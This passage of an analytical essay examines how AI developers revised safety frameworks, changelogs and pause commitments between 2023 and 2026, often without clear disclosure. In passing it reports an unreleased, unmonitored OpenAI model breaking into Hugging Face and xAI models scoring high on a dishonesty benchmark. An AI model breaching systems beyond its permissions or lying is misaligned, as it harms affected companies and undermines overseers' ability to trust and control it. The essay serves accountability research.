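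The restructuring may have loosened that duty more than the edit did. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, which has to balance the interests of shareholders, other stakeholders and the public. Balancing a purpose against profit is a weaker duty than putting the purpose first. How much weaker in OpenAI's case depends on the new company's governing documents and on a memorandum with the attorney general that Ebrahim's article mentions.

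Enforcement is also uncertain. According to an automated summary of the discussion under *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, nobody has yet held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing its public mission, and OpenAI's plan would shift enforcement from public agencies to shareholders. The summary is weak evidence on a point of law, but if it is right, restoring "safely" would change little in court.

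A mission statement probably has more effect outside court, because people decide whether to trust or support an organisation based partly on it. OpenAI says in the December 2024 post that it raised $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit whose stated goal was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors could see from that phrase what kind of organisation they were funding, and OpenAI has now removed it from its tax return too.

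OpenAI's Charter contains a much more specific promise than any version of the mission. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published new principles. Euronews (2026) compared them with the 2018 Charter and found that both contain the mission of benefiting all of humanity, but only the Charter explicitly mentions building AGI safely. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, in the present tense, with no note on how it relates to the newer principles. OpenAI has not deleted the promise to stop competing, but a reader cannot tell from the page whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

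### How to tell a deleted promise from a deleted record

A saved copy of an old page proves that certain words were once there. If they have since been removed, the company may have withdrawn a promise, stopped displaying it or rewritten a description of itself. The page would look the same in each case, so comparing it with the saved copy can't show which happened.

Showing that a company deleted a promise requires copies of the page from before and after the edit, and a check that the promise doesn't still appear elsewhere. The removal of OpenAI's ban on military uses meets this standard, because the ban was the company's own rule and OpenAI later confirmed the change.

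If the company deleted only its own record, the best evidence is the other party's copy of the original commitment. For Anthropic, that is the National Archives copy of the White House text, which includes the condition under which the commitments end. The later copy of Anthropic's page, with the entry restored, confirms that the company still acknowledged them. These documents don't show whether Anthropic kept the commitments.

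A government can also remove its own record of a company's promise. On 5 May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give government scientists new models to test for security flaws before release. According to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, the page with the details later disappeared from the department's website, and its address then redirected to the home page of the government's AI testing centre. The reason was unclear, and officials did not immediately respond to questions. The deletion alone does not show that the companies or the government had backed out.

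Comparing only two versions of a rewritten description can mislead. Someone who compared only OpenAI's returns for 2023 and 2024 would conclude that the company had just cut safety from its mission. Earlier returns show that "safely" was a late addition, and the Charter shows that the shorter mission was years old. To find out whether OpenAI's legal duties also changed, an outsider would have to compare its governing documents from before and after the restructuring. In the part of the tax form about how nonprofits make those documents public, OpenAI wrote that it made none available "except as required by law".

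## What do the changelogs of safety frameworks leave out?

Most safety frameworks have version numbers, and most companies publish some account of what they changed. This should make frameworks easier to check than web pages or tax returns, but the accounts have gaps. Zhu compared successive public versions of twelve companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment, and found material changes missing even from detailed changelogs. Some companies described a change so vaguely that readers could not tell what had changed. xAI published no accounts of its changes, and Meta narrowed its framework without giving the new file a new version number.

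### OpenAI's list of twelve changes

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), with version 2, which has a changelog of twelve numbered items in an appendix. That is more items than Zhu counted in any other company's changelog or announcement. OpenAI introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it did not promise a complete record.

The list includes some unflattering items. OpenAI disclosed that it would "deprioritize safety drills", which the beta had recommended holding at least once a year. It also listed a new section on what it might do if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The table shows six changes that the list omits or describes only in general terms.

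| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the worst case | OpenAI will test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | Tests should match the access OpenAI expects attackers to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released" | OpenAI "will consider a range of techniques" |
| Models derived from an earlier one | No exemption | They "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" if the original was below the High threshold | Not mentioned |
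| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before release, and at a checkpoint during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it | Not mentioned |
| Outside access | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, "when available and feasible" | Not mentioned |
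| Outside audits | Independent auditors will check test results and safeguards, as often as OpenAI specifies | Independent auditors check security controls | Not mentioned |
| Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results | OpenAI's leadership appoints the members in consultation with the board | OpenAI's leadership appoints the members | "Clarify the governance process" |

The exemption for derived models appears only in a footnote. It covers models OpenAI has fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose), distilled (used to train a smaller model) or quantized (compressed by storing the numbers less precisely). OpenAI has a reasonable case for not repeating every test on these models. A compressed copy usually has no new abilities, and OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it was releasing models more often than ever. But fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the original did not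 show, which was OpenAI's reason for testing fine-tuned versions in the beta. Under the footnote, OpenAI takes extra measures only if it has reason to believe that a model has become significantly more capable, and it may not find such a reason without a test.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," Adler wrote on X. Version 2 still mentions fine-tuning for models whose weights (the numbers needed to run and modify them) OpenAI plans to release, but it drops the beta's explicit promise for other models. Adler also said he was "overall happy" to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required.

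OpenAI did not specify in its old promise of outside access who would get access or for how long, but the promise applied to model releases in general. OpenAI now decides case by case whether to seek outside testing. Zhu codes both this change and the footnote as silent weakenings. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the blog post that announced version 2, mentions neither. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the appendix as a changelog because it was incomplete.

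A framework can improve overall even when its changelog is incomplete. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch judged version 2 "clearly better" than the beta, with a more sensible structure and much more on the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions. Stein-Perlman still found it "totally inadequate", partly because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

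According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework again in August 2026. Anyone who compares the next version only with version 2 will miss all six changes in the table.

### Did OpenAI disclose that it had stopped tracking persuasion?

OpenAI did disclose that it had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, the most widely discussed change of April 2025. In the beta, persuasion was one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. A model would count as High if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and as Critical if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored Medium or below after adding safeguards, so a persuasion score that remained at High or above would have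 blocked a release.

OpenAI disclosed that it had removed persuasion from its framework. In the version 2 changelog, it wrote that it would "handle risks related to persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework", through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It repeated this in the blog post and gave its reasons in the framework itself.

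The changelog is less clear about the consequences. Goldman and Kahn reported in their first sentence that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. The alternatives OpenAI listed govern how its models behave and what customers may do with them, but none sets a level of persuasive ability that would block a release.

OpenAI argued that persuasion does not fit the framework because the framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously found it reasonable to deal with persuasion through the terms of service, noting that it is hard to test before release and is a more amorphous danger than a chemical attack. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated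 content, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, argued that the downgrade ignored especially vulnerable people, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments.

OpenAI's earlier text partly supports the critics. In the beta, OpenAI described a model at the Critical level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In version 2, it did not explain why the harm from such a weapon would not be severe.

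Parts of the old persuasion category survive elsewhere. The beta included tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, and both are now among the "research categories", dangers that OpenAI studies but does not formally track. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would not know that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document from May 2026, lists "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

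### Vague descriptions

In version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind changed a Critical Capability Level for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached this level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In version 3.0, a model reaches it if it "has been used" in this way and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

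Zhu notes that the number was removed. That alone might not matter much, because "e.g. 2x" was only an example of a substantial acceleration, and Zhu's coding rules don't count dropping an example as a material change. But Google DeepMind made two other edits to the same sentence. It replaced a fixed baseline, 2020 to 2024, with "historical rates", which could mean almost any period. It also deleted "can", so a model that could speed up research no longer reaches the level until someone has used it to do so. This is probably the most important of the three edits, because a threshold is supposed to trigger precautions in time.

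Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance. Readers would have learned that definitions had changed but expected more precise ones, and this definition became less precise. Zhu codes the change as partially announced. The announcement gave more detail about an improvement: Google DeepMind would now also review the risks of large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, where it had previously reviewed only external launches.

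Google DeepMind made other parts of the framework less specific too. It replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It had also promised that safety cases, which are documented arguments that a model's risks are manageable, "will be updated through red-teaming", but now says only that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The next version, 3.1, came out in April 2026 and was the only update that Google DeepMind published without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That analysis judged it an improvement overall but found the new section on governance thin. Despite the lack of a press release, version 3.1 includes a bulleted list of changes that Zhu found more complete than the much longer announcement of version 3.0.

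Microsoft's changelog of February 2026 contains an even clearer example of a vague description. Microsoft had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve months. Microsoft described the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader could easily assume that regulators had made Microsoft review its framework more often, when it had halved the minimum frequency.

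Naver, a South Korean technology company, also removed numbers from its framework, but was more open about it. Under its 2024 framework, Naver aimed to evaluate its AI systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It dropped both figures in July 2026. Naver said in its press release that the new version "replaces a single performance-based criterion" with criteria for context, use case and impact. The release did not give the old figures, but readers could tell that the performance trigger was gone.

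### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company's models were at ASL-2 at the time. The policy defined ASL-3 and committed Anthropic "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the company would always know what the next level looked like before a model reached it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company's current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had turned the levels into sets of safety measures. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability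 thresholds for ASL-4.

Lovely answered that the original promise had been more specific. Anthropic had promised that, before training any ASL-3 model, it would define both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests to show when a model was getting close. The 2025 policy contained high-level thresholds but no such tests. In Anthropic's defence, it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and it applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution because it could not rule this out. As a commenter on the article pointed out, Anthropic had therefore arguably not yet "reached" ASL-3 in the sense of the 2023 promise.

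It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic replaced the promise in October 2024 and had met part of it by the time it became relevant. Lovely also had to correct the claim about disclosure. Anthropic's version history did not explicitly mention the commitment's removal, but a redline linked from the same page discussed the change. The loss of a promise like this one is easy to overlook because nobody has much reason to check it until its condition is nearly met, and by then the company may have rewritten the policy.

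Lovely asked the spokesperson what a commitment means if a company can change it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson answered that Anthropic could not change the policy whenever it liked, because it has a defined process for doing so. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. That process does not determine what the public learns about a change. Lovely suggested that Anthropic clearly flag any change important enough to involve the trust.

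Anthropic had made another change about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 of its policy narrowed the range of insiders, such as company employees, that the ASL-3 security standard has to guard against. A commenter under Lovely's article wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its security requirements", and Lovely agreed that this was the more significant retreat. But Anthropic published a redline showing every altered word, so Zhu counts no change in version 2.2 as silent. Zhu warns, however, that a redline does not show which edits matter or in which direction they go. The timing is easier to criticise than the disclosure, because Anthropic loosened the requirement just before having to meet it.

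Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, its largest revision, in February 2026 without publishing a redline. It explained at length why it had loosened its main promises, but Zhu found other changes that were missing from the explanation. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to "maintain a list of capabilities that we think require significant investigation" and that might need stronger safeguards.

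It also moved its commitments on security audits to a companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, without telling readers where they had gone. The earlier policy called for plans to audit the security programme, and Anthropic expected these to include sample checks of whether controls worked and periodic tests by "industry-renowned" experts. The companion document describes Anthropic's controls more generally, as "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

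The companion document has its own changelog, which covers four versions from December 2025 to July 2026. When Zhu collected the documents, the first three versions were no longer on the website that hosts the companion document. According to one entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the old text, outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic raised or lowered the tiers.

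### xAI's four revisions

xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025 and revised it ten days later. It released a full version in August 2025, then revised that in December 2025 and again in June 2026. Zhu found no changelog, version history, announcement or other statement for any of the four revisions.

The August 2025 version weakened a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards. It also limited deployment to models that lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for dishonesty, and xAI planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. In June 2026, xAI replaced the MASK limit with a general statement that it "applies a systemic risk acceptance criteria to each identified risk", with a margin of security.

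The old limit was lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed, but it was useful because anyone could compare it with a published score. Gallagher made this comparison for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A week after the limit first appeared, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher disagreed, arguing that the risk of losing control may be greater when models carry out tasks on their own. Another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, later scored 49%.

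The new wording may have one advantage, because it applies to every risk that xAI identifies, and a single honesty benchmark measures little about most of them. But the sentence that replaced the limit contains no figure, so nobody could use it with a MASK score to show that xAI had broken its own rule. Zhu codes the change as a weakening.

xAI was equally silent about its improvements. Zhu found commitments that it had added or strengthened in each of the last three revisions, and it told readers about none of those either. The lack of any account does at least make clear that readers have to compare the texts themselves, while a long changelog can give the impression that someone has already done it for them.

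### Files replaced under the same version number

Zhu found nine same-label re-uploads by comparing copies saved on different dates. Only one contained material changes.

| Framework | Date of new file | What changed | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, version 1.0 | 20 July 2024 | Newer scores in the explanation of a threshold for coding ability | No |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | 1 November 2024 | A link to the first version | No |
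| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 13 February 2025 | The spelling of a contributor's surname | No |
| Microsoft, version 1 | 26 February 2025 | Repairs to garbled text | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 28 March 2025 | A new page recording a corrected link | No |
| Meta, version 1.1 | 28 March 2025 | Which models the framework covers, and what triggers a decision not to release one | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | 2 April 2025 | A line missing from the table of contents | No |
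| OpenAI, version 2 | 11 June 2025 | Punctuation, and a duplicated passage | No |
| xAI, August 2025 version | 22 August 2025 | "AISI" removed from the organisations that xAI named in connection with its bioweapons filter | No |

Most of these edits are routine corrections that any publisher makes, and fixing a misspelt surname doesn't warrant a new version number. Google DeepMind even added a note about its corrected link.

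Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. In the March file, it deleted the words "match or" from the sentence that defines which models the framework covers. The framework had applied to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced capabilities, but now it applied only to models that exceeded them. It would therefore no longer cover a Meta model exactly as capable as its strongest competitor's.

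Meta could have defended this edit by arguing that a model that only matches what is already available may add little new danger. OpenAI likewise tracks only risks that existing tools do not already create. But Meta published no account of the new file, so it never made this argument in public, and readers had no sign of a change they might dispute.

Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model. The February text referred to a model that would help bring about "a catastrophic outcome", and the March text to one that would help carry out "a threat scenario". In another passage, it changed "i.e." to "e.g.", which turned a complete list of what makes a danger new into a list of examples. Zhu does not count this edit as material.

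In April 2026, Meta published version 2 of its safety framework under a new title, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, with an itemised changelog. By then, "version 1.1" could refer to either of two texts that covered different sets of models. Readers who want to know how version 2 changed the framework's scope first have to find out which version 1.1 they have.

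## What happened to the promises to pause or to withhold a dangerous model?

The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to halt training or release until the safeguards are ready. Between October 2024 and April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all loosened such promises or made exceptions to them. Anthropic loosened the same promise twice, the first time without telling readers and the second time with a long public explanation.

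### Anthropic's pause in 2023 and 2024

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a similar statement from Anthropic, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

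Version 2.0, from October 2024, gave Anthropic another option if it could not immediately put in place the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed. The company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler than the full standard, as long as they gave the same level of assurance.

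Zhu codes this as a silent weakening. The changelog for version 2.0, still included in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has eleven entries, and none mentions the pause. In its opening lines, Anthropic wrote that the policy had become more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic could defend that sentence because the interim measures had to be as good as the ones they replaced, and the policy still contained a narrower pause. In the May 2025 text that Zhu quotes, Anthropic promised to pause training of any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place. It also promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. But Anthropic would now decide for itself whether substitute measures were good enough for work to continue, an option the 2023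 wording had not given it. A reader who relied on the changelog would have had no reason to look for this difference.

The table follows the promise through its two revisions.

| Version | What Anthropic promised if safeguards were not ready | What it told readers about the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause scaling, delay deployment, or both | (first version) |
| 2.0, October 2024 | To reduce the interim risk promptly, with substitute measures if necessary | That it was maintaining its commitment |
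| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay its most capable models, but only under certain conditions about competitors | That it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" |

### What version 3.0 removed

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up the idea of pausing regardless of what other companies did. Its policy now separates recommendations for the whole industry at each level of danger from Anthropic's own plans. The company uses the recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

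For the most capable models, Anthropic's recommendations for developers differ widely from its own plans. Once a model crosses the threshold of being able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by misusing the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and its safeguards, and publish risk reports.

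The surviving promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that reach the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

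The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic would have had to pause in such a race if its own safeguards were late. The appendix also contains no promise to delay a model whose main danger is that it could help novices make known biological weapons, which is what the ASL-3 deployment safeguards were mainly for. Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve those safeguards.

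Anthropic disclosed the change, but some of its accounts were much clearer than others. In its announcement, Anthropic explained at length why it wanted more realistic commitments, so Zhu counts the lost pause as announced. But the word "pause" never appears in the announcement. In the version history on its website, Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the reasoning, but names only two specific changes, the addition of safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic is more direct in the policy's introduction, where it recalls that it had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", and explains why it no longer makes that promise. News outlets put the lost pause in their headlines.

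### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. It says the least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also quotes this remark.

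In its announcement, Anthropic added that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. It had hoped that models reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case.

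Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements. It had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own at reasonable cost, but higher levels might require protection against the world's most capable attackers. RAND, an American research organisation, describes its highest standard of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

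Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and took significant responsibility for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He worried, among other things, that a hard commitment puts a company under pressure to declare that a dangerous capability is absent. This could happen in cases like Anthropic's decision, two weeks before version 3.0, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". There is no evidence that the policy influenced the decision, but a company has an obvious interest in choosing the answer that restricts it less when a judgement is this close.

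Version 3.0 reduces that pressure but does not remove it. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only if it decides that a model is "highly capable", so it still has a reason to decide that the model is not.

Critics responded that people had relied on the promise. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy bound the company in advance. The commenter had asked them whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to advance the state of AI, and they had answered that the policy, unlike that promise, was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This objection holds even if Anthropic is right about competitors, because it concerns what the company led people to believe. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave.

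In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. He also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The question is serious because Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top" in which other companies copied its policy, and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Companies that follow Anthropic's lead may also copy the exceptions in its policy.

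Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless competitors went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the rule openly before it had to choose between following and breaking it. This timing counts in Anthropic's favor, but it also means that nobody could find out whether the company would keep its promise under pressure.

### Exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

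OpenAI made its precautions depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI disclosed this clearly. The clause is item 11 in the changelog, and Zhu uses it as a model of an announced weakening. OpenAI also set conditions in its blog post on version 2, saying it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The promise of public acknowledgement is especially useful because OpenAI cannot quietly use the exception without breaking its own rules.

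Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025. When deciding whether to deploy a model, it can now consider how much risk the model adds relative to competitors. Zhu classes this provision as one of 17 weakenings in that revision, and finds that Google DeepMind's announcement fully identified none of them.

There is a reasonable argument for both clauses. Withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm if anyone can already get it from a competitor. But if several companies reason this way, one careless release can give all of them grounds to relax, and each relaxed release adds to the grounds for the next. OpenAI's conditions limit this somewhat, since it has to stay more protective than the company it is responding to.

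### Meta's "Do not release"

In April 2026, Meta dropped its rule against releasing models that reach its High threshold, and the change did not depend on competitors. Meta recorded the difference between its first and second frameworks in its changelog: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" Few entries in any company's changelog give both the old rule and the new one this clearly.

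The entry may overstate the change. Under the old framework, Meta also planned to add safeguards that would bring a High model's risk down to moderate, which implies it could then release the model. Under the new one, it still will not deploy a High model externally unless it has "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower and can withstand deliberate attacks. That standard is stricter than anything in the old passage. Zhu therefore codes the change as a weakening but flags it as mixed.

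The new rule depends heavily on how Meta judges the evidence. An outsider could tell whether Meta had broken a plain rule against release by knowing only that a model is High and that Meta has released it. Checking the new rule also requires assessing whether Meta's safeguards are strong enough, which is difficult without access to its tests.

### The AI Safety Index's verdict

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that all four companies had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if they approached their red lines. Its reviewers wrote that the shifting goalposts had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back" in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments". It made no equivalent recommendation to OpenAI or Meta.

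For the index, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators as a guide and deciding for themselves how much each one counted. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the loss of the pause commitments affected the grades or whether the reviewers disagreed about it. Anthropic still received the best grade for its safety framework, a B-.

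Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several prominent researchers and advocates on the panel share its concerns. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused AI companies of "sprinting toward a cliff" when the index came out. Reviewers with these views may be less inclined to accept Anthropic's argument that pausing while other companies continue could make the world less safe.

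The texts support the index on the direction of change. Zhu also found that each of the four companies had weakened its promised response to a dangerous result. But the phrase "pledges to pause unilaterally" fits Anthropic much better than Meta, whose old rule applied to releasing a model outside the company. OpenAI gave itself a conditional exception but kept its requirement for safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute also noticed that the companies had begun to speak more favourably of slowing down. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms they could verify, and no company committed to going first.

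### Delays without a promise

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless held back some training in the second half of 2026 without waiting for others. OpenAI paused in August after assessing Astra and after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It then required new monitoring during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for its most capable models, although this takes about 20% more computing power.

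The rule that Critical models need safeguards during development probably contributed to OpenAI's decision. But OpenAI is rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company builds. Version 2 was still the newest in Zhu's collection from around September. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by early December, so it is unclear whether it will keep the rule on Critical models or the clause on competitors.

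Anthropic has revised its policy four times since version 3.0 without restoring the general pause. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require a pause. It now says it "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases. On Zhu's scale for ranking obligations, "consider" is level with "may" and two steps below "will".

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees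 off teams that advance its models' capabilities, partly to work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended.

In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a "higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" and wanted the extra weeks to improve both. No security or safety incident had prompted the delay.

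This delay closely resembles what Anthropic promised in 2023, because it held back its next model when its safety measures fell short of what it wanted for that model. The delay also counts against the broadest version of the argument for dropping the promise, which is that no AI company can slow down by itself without regulation. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested this, and nine months later Anthropic did slow down by itself, at least briefly.

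Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads will seldom apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A lead of a few months hardly provides that evidence.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects the delay to achieve much less than Amodei suggests. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues, though this estimate is probably slightly low. Lifland finds another measure in Amodei's essay more promising. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing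 this as AI sped up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Lifland's group wants AI companies to pause such research as soon as possible, so it has high standards for what counts as slowing down.

Anthropic has delayed a model to its own disadvantage before. At a Council on Foreign Relations *CEO Speaker Series* event, Amodei recalled that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. Anthropic had no scaling policy then, so it can delay a model without a written promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

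Both delays happened when Anthropic's leaders thought waiting was worthwhile, but a promise to pause matters most when they would rather go ahead. Anthropic chose the standard for the 2026 delay, its length and when to tell the public. If it had started training in November as planned, it would probably not have broken any published rule on pausing, and outsiders might never have learned of its doubts about its security. Under the 2023 policy, outsiders could at least have compared its safeguards with a published list and argued that it had to stop.

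In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time, but as of 2 December Anthropic had not written them into its policy.

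## How much of a revision can a reader learn from the company's own account?

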